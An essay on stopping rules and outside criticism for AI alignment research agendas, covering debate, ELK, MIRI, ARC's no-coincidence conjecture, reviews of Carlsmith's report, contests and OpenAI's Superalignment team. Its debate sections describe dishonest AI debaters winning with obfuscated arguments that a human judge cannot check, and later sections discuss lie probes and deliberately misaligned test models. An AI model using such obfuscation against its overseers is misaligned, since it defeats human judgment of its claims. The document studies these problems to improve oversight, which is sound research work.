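Experiments with people exposed a flaw in debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI on questions too hard for humans to judge. One AI defends an answer by splitting its argument into smaller claims, the other attacks one of those claims, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a long piece of software and another that reviews it. Their argument narrows to which version of a library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest.

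*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the debaters. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, so the researchers imposed a strict format. Some made ambiguous statements and chose the meaning later, so the researchers added a rule that let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement, which would not know how the debate had gone since. This is possible when the debater is an AI. These fixes worked well enough for the research to continue.

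The researchers had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that a certain enormous number is prime, when the honest debater has a reliable test showing that it isn't. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into two parts and argues that neither contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, which could take far more computing than anyone has.

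A judge might learn to distrust an argument that crude. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these looked much like honest ones. If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the mistake 98% of the time. When she misses it, she sees exactly what she would see if the argument were sound.

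Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding was that people could regularly create it in ordinary language, and this changed what its discoverers thought debate could do. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing can lead a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano called this earlier hope "overly optimistic" and concluded that with realistic debaters we can trust only the answers to problems in a class called MA, which mathematicians believe is much smaller. These are roughly the problems whose answers have a written proof short enough for the judge to check, with some help from random choices.

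Christiano moved on to ELK because he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if debate worked, while Irving continued with debate. A 2024 version of debate avoided obfuscation by making the debaters write out their whole argument, but this gave up debate's main advantage, which is that the debaters only have to argue over one small part.

### A partial repair

The 2025 prover-estimator protocol still narrows the argument to one claim at a time but changes the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, splits her argument into claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim, and in the last round a person judges it. The stakes grow each round, so the reward for catching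 Bob's error late outweighs everything at stake in earlier rounds.

In the prime-number example, Bob could give each half of Alice's argument a 50% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which half is false either, so she can do no better than chance at picking the figure that is too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find such probabilities with computation comparable to Alice's.

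The drawback is that honest arguments can fail if they are long and delicate. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and Bob gives each step a 99% chance. If he treats the steps as independent, he can give the conclusion only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰), even though he is off by just one percentage point on each step. Now suppose Alice has three independent pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough. If Bob gives each a 90% chance, he has to give the conclusion about 97%. The protocol needs arguments like the second, which the researchers call stable, and it rejects arguments like the first whether they are true or false.

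Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the comments, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked for a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same, but the protocol rejects both. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading".

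The paper's own main theorem then turned out to be flawed. The July 2026 version says that an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, and that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, its last three authors, found and fixed the error. This version keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) built on the new protocol before it was published, and lists freedom from obfuscated arguments among its requirements. A later attempt to train language models with the protocol failed, and the experimenters did not think small scale alone explained the failure. UK AISI, the government institute where Irving did this work, lists open problems such as reducing the computation Bob needs and letting the debaters use counterarguments again.

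### What survival proves

A proposal that survives every known attack may only have faced weak attackers. Suppose that one proposal in ten is sound, and that an attacker finds the flaw in an unsound one half the time. After one failed attack, the chance that the proposal is sound rises from 10% to 18%. After three failed attacks, the chance is 47% if the attacks were independent, but it stays near 18% if all three attackers think alike.

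The entries to ARC's ELK contest show how similarly people can think about the same problem. A team should therefore look for breakers with different training, such as a cryptographer or an auditor, and pay them for success. It also helps if someone other than the breakers decides who won. In ARC's contest the organisers did both jobs, and they admitted to making fuzzy judgement calls and to shifting their standards slightly between the two halves.

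Builders can also keep patching a proposal forever. ARC therefore has the breaker attack a whole category of methods first, and ask for details only if that fails. A counterexample to the category makes it unnecessary to break each method separately.

### When breaks should end an agenda

A counterexample should end an agenda only if it applies to the agenda's central claim. To check this, a team can write down that claim and, after each round, record what the breaker had to assume and what the builder gave up to avoid the counterexample. The agenda is improving if the breaker needs increasingly strange assumptions, even if every proposal fails. But if the builder keeps giving things up, the agenda may be surviving only because it promises less than it did at first.

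A reasonable rule is to stop when either of these happens by a date set in advance, with an outsider as judge:

- The same counterexample defeats three proposals that the team had described beforehand as different, including one designed to escape it, and nobody can name a testable assumption that would rule the counterexample out.
- What remains of the central claim no longer covers the use that justified the agenda.

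The choice of three is a judgement, and a team with no rival working on the same idea might choose four. A team that stops should publish the counterexample, because it may show others why the problem is hard. ARC hoped to find either a solution or a case that defeats every method it could think of.

By this rule, continuing ELK after the prize was justified, but only narrowly. ARC repeatedly used the human simulator as a counterexample, but each time had to give it new abilities or assume a less convenient world. Debate also passes the test about repeated counterexamples, because the 2025 protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but too little of the original claim may remain. The researchers could test this by asking skilled debaters to find stable arguments for the correct answers to the 2020 physics questions. If the debaters succeeded on only a few questions by the agreed date,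 the researchers should end the agenda or settle for a narrower use.

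## Stopping rules for theoretical agendas

Researchers can look for counterexamples only once they have a proposal. Some spend years on an earlier task, such as working out what it would mean for a machine to have a goal or to deceive someone, and run few experiments. An agenda like this may have no results in its third year, whether it will eventually succeed or fail.

Years without results are evidence against a theoretical agenda if the team says beforehand how quickly a sound agenda would produce them. Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of being sound, and that an unsound one never produces a result that counts. If a sound agenda had a 40% chance of producing one each year, three years without any would lower the chance that this one is sound to 5%. If the yearly chance were only 10%, they would lower it to 15%. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about the same three years unless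 they have agreed on the expected pace and on what counts as a result.

### A deadline: MIRI from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, began looking for new foundations for advanced AI. Most current systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI's researchers thought systems built this way would be too opaque to align. In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), called the aim "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He admitted that the evidence for progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, but wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

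Two years later, MIRI announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some moved to other work, and some kept trying to rescue the project.

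MIRI could stop without knowing the cause because it believed it had a deadline. If advanced AI arrives before a slow theory is finished, the theory won't help even if it is correct. This is a good reason to end theoretical work, and a team can turn it into a rule by announcing a minimum pace. MIRI already predicted each year's progress in each research area, a job Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Such predictions become a kill criterion if the team also states how little progress would make it stop.

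Not knowing why the agenda failed matters more to other researchers than to MIRI. They should avoid the theory if it was wrong, but might try again if MIRI carried out the work badly. They had little evidence to tell which had happened, because MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default.

### New results or only repairs

Imre Lakatos also proposed a way to judge the revisions that scientists make to protect a programme's core. A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and some of them come true, as when astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the return of Halley's comet decades in advance. It is degenerating if its revisions only explain away failures. In theoretical work, the nearest equivalent to a successful prediction is a revision that also solves a problem it wasn't designed to solve.

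MIRI could claim a success of this kind. While working on the new directions, Soares unexpectedly found a solution to the original version of a problem from MIRI's older agenda. But he had not yet published it, so outsiders could not check whether it was as good as he thought.

Lakatos set no limit on how long a degenerating programme may continue, since it might recover. A team that wants to use his test must decide how many failed revisions it will accept. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), an online dialogue, describes a project that could have benefited from such a limit. Kwa spent a year from September 2022, the second half part-time, in a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team began by studying the "sharp left turn", the possibility that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. It ended up studying idealised reasoning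 in general.

The team usually examined an idea for a few days to a few months, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it. This kept the team from getting stuck, but Kwa thinks the team learned very little from the ideas it dropped. He also thinks the project produced too few concrete problems, which left it with almost no feedback. Dropping individual ideas quickly did not help the team judge whether to drop the whole project.

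His teammates partly disagreed. Jeremy Gillen called his experience "strongly positive", although he thought the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He believed they were there to learn how to turn vague confusions into concrete problems, and that they had done this several times. Peter Barnett thought they had often lost months on ideas that Soares did not find promising.

In an example Gillen considers typical, he wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which led them back to problems MIRI had worked on years before. Gillen came to understand those problems much better, but found nothing new to other people. The work was useful training but not progress by Lakatos's test.

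A team that records what each failure rules out can also note whether anyone knew it before. If ten entries in a row rule out nothing new, the team should probably change the project and not just the idea.

### A conjecture that could sink an agenda

ARC has tried to give its agenda something closer to a decisive test. After its work on eliciting latent knowledge, it set out to explain why trained neural networks perform so well and to use those explanations to predict dangerous behaviour. This plan depends on the assumption that such explanations exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states part of that assumption mathematically.

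The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 0s and 1s so that different inputs always give different outputs. For strings of 3*n* digits, 2²ⁿ inputs end in *n* zeros, and a random scrambling gives each of these about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros. With *n* = 10, about a thousand of the roughly one million such inputs should produce one. The chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

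If a circuit has no such inputs, there should be a reason other than luck. For example, a circuit that flips every digit has none because it turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that a single fast checking program can recognise reasons like this. For every circuit with the surprising property, some reasonably short hint should make the program accept the circuit, while for 99% of random circuits no hint should.

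ARC wants to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then "lose faith" that neural networks are explainable and change research direction. Few alignment groups have named a mathematical statement that would count so heavily against their own agenda if it proved false.

The conjecture has a serious weakness as a stopping condition, though, because refuting it may be almost impossible. ARC describes it as a much weaker version of NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a puzzle of a certain broad kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. If this claim were true, the proofs could serve as the hints and the conjecture would follow. So anyone who refuted the conjecture would also show that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, which mathematicians have been trying to prove for more than fifty years. This assumes that the surprising property is as rare among random circuits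 as ARC expects. If it isn't, Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. A proof of the conjecture is also unlikely, since ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it.

ARC also says it is "not wedded" to its conjecture's wording. It had already rejected two earlier versions, one partly because a checker could pass just by trying the circuit on a few random inputs. These corrections were sensible, because such a trick has nothing to do with whether explanations exist. But a team that can reword its conjecture whenever it is refuted can escape any refutation, so it should write down beforehand which failures would show only that the wording was poor and which would count against the idea.

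### Solving a small case by a date

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes an agenda that had since come to centre on the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, researchers can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well by analysing its internal numbers as by running it on random inputs.

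In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer, who works at ARC, describes a method that beats random sampling on a simple type of network. That result is an average over networks with random weights, but ARC's plan depends on trained networks. Finding the structure that training adds is among the oldest parts of the agenda, and Winer says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them "a huge red flag", which would be a kill criterion if it had a deadline.

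Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and expects to spend six months mainly on this agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He describes the agenda as two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than a 50% chance to the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon.

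The no-coincidence conjecture concerns the first bet, so even a proof of it would not settle the second, riskier one. ARC could test both on a small case, for example by training a small network with a rare flaw and checking whether ARC's method estimates how often the flaw appears more accurately than sampling does with the same computing time. If ARC could not do this for any trained network after a year, that would be evidence against the second bet.

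Christiano calls the agenda "falsifiable", and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. This is unusually specific for theoretical work, but it would be more useful if he also named the result that would convince him the agenda had failed.

### Use by other people

A good theory should eventually be useful to other researchers. Kwa suggests that theorists first solve the problems they care about, then check whether the same approach solves other people's problems.

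People outside ARC have taken up some of its work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists a paper by John Dunbar that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimation methods. This shows that outsiders find the problems interesting. It would be stronger evidence if someone used ARC's methods to solve a problem of their own, such as finding a flaw in a network they had trained.

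Outsiders can also become less convinced as they learn more. David Matolcsi worked at ARC for just over a year, and explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of its approach. ARC recommends his critique to readers.

This test can reject young theories too early, because they may need years before anyone can use them. Soares said that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and weren't supposed to. The test also can't work while a group keeps its results private. Soares listed the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks of MIRI's secrecy, and said donors would find it harder to judge whether its research deserved support. A group that gives up this kind of evidence needs a stricter deadline, or a few trusted outsiders who can see all its work.

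### How long to be patient

The best argument for patience is that some correct ideas took a long time to become clear. Soares cites Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena but could record his understanding only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in a few equations. Archimedes solved calculus problems nearly two thousand years before anyone formalized it. A funder would have been wrong to demand a finished theory from Faraday or Archimedes.

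But Faraday and Archimedes both had results before their theories became rigorous. Faraday had experiments, and other mathematicians could check the areas and volumes that Archimedes calculated. These cases support waiting for a theory to become rigorous, but not waiting indefinitely for a first result. They are also famous because they succeeded, so we can't infer from them how many similar efforts failed.

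Kwa gives an opposing example he heard at a workshop. In the 1940s and 1950s, John von Neumann tried to work out the principles of life from theory. He reasoned correctly that organisms must pass on information in digital form, but got little further. People with X-ray data found the structure of DNA. Kwa later added that a reader's comment gives important context to this story, and one case can't show that theory will fail for AI.

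Patience also takes researchers away from other work. MIRI noted that time spent trying to rescue its own project was time not spent looking for a better plan. A patient team can still agree on a budget, after which it has to argue for more time as if proposing something new. To help decide when to give up, Gillen planned to practise on problems that resembled his own, partly to test his competence. If he could solve those but made no progress on the real one, he would have better reason to blame the problem rather than himself.

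### A rule for a theory of lying

Suppose that one of the probe project's five researchers works only on the theory of what counts as a lie. His central claim is that a single definition, based on how a model arrives at its answer, can separate lies from honest mistakes and trained reflexes. In month one, he and the outside researcher who applies the project's other criteria agree on these conditions:

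- He has twelve months. To continue after that he must submit a new proposal, which the funder will compare with other uses of his time.
- At the end of month six he receives ten small networks that an engineer has built by hand and that he has never seen. Some lie, some are mistaken and some have only a reflex. If his definition sorts fewer than eight correctly, the work ends.
- If anyone finds a lying network and a mistaken one that the definition can't tell apart, he has two months to name a testable assumption that rules the pair out. He may exclude networks unlike any that developers use. He may not exclude models that play a character, because auditors will meet them.
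- He logs each revision of the definition. If three in a row settle no case except the ones he wrote them for, the work ends.
- In month twelve, two colleagues separately use the definition to label 200 answers from real models. If they agree on fewer than 180, or on no more than they did without it, he can't apply for more time.

Someone guessing at random among the three kinds of network would get eight or more right only about once in 300 attempts. A definition that is right 90% of the time would pass 93% of the time. The engineer should choose clear cases, because a network that people disagree about can't be used to test the definition.

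The last condition doesn't guarantee correct labels, since two people can agree on a wrong one. But the probe team needs to apply labels consistently, and a definition that doesn't help them do so is of little use to the project. If the work ends early, the theorist publishes each definition with the case where it failed, then spends his remaining months checking the probe's labels.

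## Getting criticism from outside: commissioned reviews and contests

The outside researcher who applies the probe team's stopping rules has known the project since month one. After most of a year, she may have adopted some of the team's assumptions, and she can't be expert in everything the probe depends on. A team or its funder can get a fresh opinion by commissioning a review or sponsoring a contest. Sometimes critics also offer their views without being asked.

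| | Who picks the critic | Who pays | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned review | Usually the funder | The funder | The team, if its next grant depends on the review |
| Contest | Critics choose to enter, and judges choose the winners | The sponsor, but only for winning entries | Nobody, unless the sponsor promises to reply |
| Uninvited critique | The critics | The critics, with their own time | Nobody, though silence may look bad |

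### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Most of MIRI's research was mathematical theory about how a reliable AI should reason. Open Philanthropy found this work especially hard to evaluate because it didn't always fit an academic subfield and few people clearly had the background to assess it.

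MIRI picked five of its best recent results, favouring work by newer staff at the request of its funder, Open Philanthropy. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only two people close to Open Philanthropy assessed it. One programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

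Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing risks from AI, particularly if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made a grant at all because it was unsure of its own verdict and valued MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

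### What the reviewers could and couldn't settle

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares how he expected them to turn out. He published his forecasts and replied to 24 passages from the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

He predicted the reception of a paper about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements well. He gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find it "meh", and neither of its two outside reviewers was excited by it. He was less accurate about a paper on software that proves theorems about its own reasoning. He gave only a 10% chance that an outside reviewer would find it "good", but its one outside reviewer considered it technically impressive. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result of a third paper incorrect. A reviewer then found several problems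 in its proofs, including the proof of the main theorem, and couldn't establish whether the results were valid. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired, and MIRI published clarifications.

An outside expert can find a gap in a proof without agreeing with MIRI about anything else, but it was harder to judge whether the work was worth doing. One adviser preferred research like a recent fix for systematic overoptimism in a popular learning algorithm. Soares agreed that such research was valuable, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it anyway. He traced most of the disagreement to two questions that a review of five results could not settle: how hard it is to align advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how much basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first.

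MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, an unimpressed reaction is only weak evidence of a lack of progress. Suppose a reviewer is unimpressed 80% of the time when there has been real progress and 90% of the time when there hasn't. If the chance of real progress was 50% before the review, an unimpressed review lowers it only to 47%, while an enthusiastic one raises it to 67%.

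In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. It was still more confident in two of the papers than the reviewers were, because those papers had led directly to logical induction.

Open Philanthropy had said it was unlikely to keep supporting MIRI after two or three years without a stronger case for the research, but it soon made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. One main reason it gives is a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. It also worried less that a big grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the field. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research.

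The calculation above shows why one enthusiastic review might reasonably outweigh several unenthusiastic ones. But a funder that keeps commissioning reviews will eventually get an enthusiastic one. If 13 independent reviewers read the same work, the chance that at least one is enthusiastic is 94% with real progress and 75% without it, so knowing only that at least one was enthusiastic raises the probability of real progress from 50% to only 56%. This was less of a problem for Open Philanthropy, because most of the earlier reviewers had not seen logical induction. Still, a funder should decide how many reviewers to consult before it reads the first review.

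### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy also sought reviews of an argument by one of its own employees. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

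0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Twelve reviewers allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their comments. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%, with a median of about 3%. When reviewers disagree this much, whoever chooses them strongly influences the average. It helps that Open Philanthropy published each reviewer's reasons, including those of reviewers who thought Carlsmith was far too worried or far too calm.

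The format of the review affected the answers too. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, was surprised that his six probabilities implied a risk of only 0.4%, when he would have guessed a couple of percent. Small doubts about each premise compound, so lowering all six probabilities from 80% to 70% cuts the total from 26% to 12%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report clear and well reasoned but its 5% risk estimate "much too low". In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland (2022) objected to framing the question as how we might avoid a catastrophe rather than how we could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing could bias everyone's estimates downward.

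Carlsmith's replies made the reviews more useful. While discussing with Daniel Kokotajlo how soon powerful AI might arrive, he discovered that he had misread one of Kokotajlo's premises and agreed to edit his reply. Their views turned out to be closer than they had thought. Carlsmith put the chance of powerful AI by 2030 at 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at 50%. Kokotajlo saw little left to argue about, but Carlsmith thought the difference could still matter for decisions. Carlsmith made less progress with Garfinkel, who wrote after a review and a reply that they still didn't understand each other's views on what it means for an AI to plan.

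By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen to over 10%, further from the median reviewer's. Open Philanthropy then paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, mostly over shorter periods. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they put the risk at 1%, and that they found his first three premises more likely than he had and the last three much less likely.

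Carlsmith moved a little towards the forecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how much to trust them on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. These are respectable reasons, but almost anyone who disagrees with a panel of forecasters could give them. Carlsmith points out that if a higher figure from the panel would have made him more confident, a lower one should make him less confident. He also admits that he didn't explicitly forecast their answer. Soares's forecasts for MIRI were rough, but they let readers see which criticisms he had expected.

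### Contests

A contest can attract critics whom the sponsor of a commissioned review would not think to ask. In 2022 *Announcing a contest* offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that later collapsed along with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. The organisers received 341 entries and eventually gave $120,000 to 31 of them.

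Jennifer Lin won $20,000, one of the top prizes, for a review of an influential forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. She questioned whether just making the AI designs of 2022 bigger would lead to general AI, and whether anyone could define a set of designs that was small enough to search but still included a successful one. The judges liked that she challenged central assumptions, but wanted more help for people who have to act before anyone settles these questions. Alex Bates won $25,000 for two entries. In one, he rebuilt the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare charities, and criticised its lack of uncertainty analysis. An outside expert called this entry a gift to GiveWell, but the judges weren't sure that it should change any of GiveWell's recommendations.

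In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries is enthusiastic about the contest overall and counts dozens of new points. But almost all the academic papers criticised a version of the movement that was years out of date, and most entrants made the same points as one another, some of which critics had been making since 2011. ARC's ELK prize also drew many similar entries. The judge also says the contest led people to present ordinary disagreements and suggested improvements as attacks, and that the best criticism was never submitted because "it would be unseemly for the author to win".

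Judging also takes a lot of time. Two people spending an hour each on 341 entries would use more than four person-months. The judges didn't all read every entry, and some of the $1,000 prizes were decided by only two scores. Judges who are short of time or lack the technical background to check an argument may reward good writing over sound arguments. A sponsor could reduce this risk by asking each entrant to name one claim that is wrong and a way to test it.

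Open Philanthropy ran its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest to find new considerations that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It offered $225,000 for six winning entries, with first prizes of $50,000. In the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, someone asked whether the winners, who were mostly less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy was, had made it less worried too. The organiser replied that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton", even among the staff who had acted as judges.

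Separately from its own contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of human extinction. Open Philanthropy considered the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

A contest can still be worthwhile if it changes minds slowly. The judge of the 2022 contest thinks fundamental criticism works over about three years, by making people notice a problem the next time they meet it. In the judge's view, they later forget where the idea came from. If so, the benefit is nearly impossible to measure. A sponsor could at least ask its judges to write down a few probabilities before they read the entries and again a year later.

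### Criticism nobody asked for

In March 2023 an anonymous group published a long critique of Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment lab founded two years earlier. Redwood had received about $21 million, a third of it to run a shared office. The critics argued that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers, communicated too little with the wider field, and had produced too little for its funding. They had sent Redwood a draft and invited it to respond.

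One of their examples was a project to train a language model never to describe an injury. They called its failure "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences without success.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood on follow-up work, replied that this way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad. People had told him that several of his own most successful projects would fail. To illustrate his objection, suppose 10% of ambitious projects succeed, and experts dismiss 95% of the future failures but also 80% of the future successes. A project that an expert dismisses then still has an 8.6% chance of success, compared with 10% for ambitious projects overall. To make a stronger case against a project, critics have to point to something the team could have checked.

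Steinhardt thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had been slow to see that its approaches weren't working. The follow-up work took several months to reach a stopping point, and he thought one or two should have been enough. Some of the delay came from not knowing the literature, including a few weeks lost on a variant of a standard problem. The critics agreed that they hadn't meant to attack the choice of problem and promised to make this clearer. Some of them also raised their opinion of one of Redwood's leaders as a researcher. They still thought more reading at the start could have saved effort.

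Uninvited critics can raise subjects that a commissioned reviewer might avoid. Redwood's critics pointed out that a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, sat on Redwood's board, and that many Open Philanthropy staff worked in Redwood's office. They worried that these ties would make it hard for Open Philanthropy to judge Redwood impartially. A reviewer chosen by Open Philanthropy might have had the same difficulty.

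But outsiders often have to judge with poor information. Much of Redwood's research was unpublished, and only some of the critique's reviewers had seen any of it. The critics also compared Redwood with CHAI, an academic lab at Berkeley. Redwood had about 3.5 times as much money but, in their view, less than 3.5 times the output. They acknowledged that Redwood compared better per researcher, since the two groups had similar numbers of people working on alignment. Because the critics were anonymous, readers couldn't check their expertise or whether they had conflicts of interest.

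### A commission for the probe project

The probe project is too small to justify a contest, so its funder commissions two critics. The outside researcher draws up these terms in month nine:

- She chooses the critics, and the team may veto one name. One critic has trained lie probes and doubts that a general detector is possible. The other is a statistician who has never worked on them.
- Each critic works for 100 hours in months ten and eleven. The funder pays a fixed fee whatever they conclude, plus a bonus for any error that changes a main figure by more than two percentage points.
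- The critics receive the code, the data, the raw scores and the forecast log. They do not see the topics reserved for the month-twelve test.
- They recompute the main figures and try to match the probe with the simplest method they can find. They then estimate the chance that it will reach 95% of lies caught at 1% false alarms, and name one experiment that would change their estimate.
- Before they start, each team member writes down what the critics will probably find and which findings should change the plan.
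- The critics number their objections. Within two weeks the team accepts each one and says what it will change, rejects it with a reason, or sets a date for testing it. The funder holds back the next payment until the team has answered them all.
- The critics may add a page in reply. The funder publishes the reviews and the replies when the project ends.

The critics see the team's pre-mortem list only after submitting their first draft. If they raise a serious problem missing from the list, the outside researcher learns something about the team's blind spots as well as about the probe.

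The critics work for 200 hours in total, or about 1.25 person-months in a project of 90 person-months. The team's replies will take more time, and MIRI's experience suggests that the funder should budget for them.

The two critics may well disagree. If one gives the probe a 5% chance and the other 50%, the average of 27.5% is a poor basis for deciding whether to continue, because it reflects neither opinion. The outside researcher should ask both to predict the results of the experiments they named. The experiment on which their predictions differ most should come first, and if it takes less than a month, she can have the result before the month-twelve review.

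## Judging alignment agendas against the targets they announced

The probe project's two critics need its code, its data and 200 hours to judge whether it is on track. When a group has announced what it will achieve and by when, outsiders can judge it with less work by waiting for the date and comparing the result with the target. This works only if the target is precise and the group lets someone else see the evidence.

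### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts from the problem that people can't reliably supervise an AI much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing to have it align more capable systems. To make sure that the automated researcher was itself aligned, the team would

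1. train it on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, with other AI systems helping to evaluate its answers
2. search its behaviour and its internals automatically for problems
3. train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that these methods detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI defined success in a footnote as persuading "the machine learning and safety community" that its solution works. Companies don't usually leave this judgment to outsiders, but OpenAI didn't define who belongs to this community or how many of them it had to convince. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed about the risk from AI by a factor of millions, so unanimity seems unlikely. OpenAI also set no dated milestones between the first year and the fourth.

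OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. Five months later Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including co-founder John Schulman.

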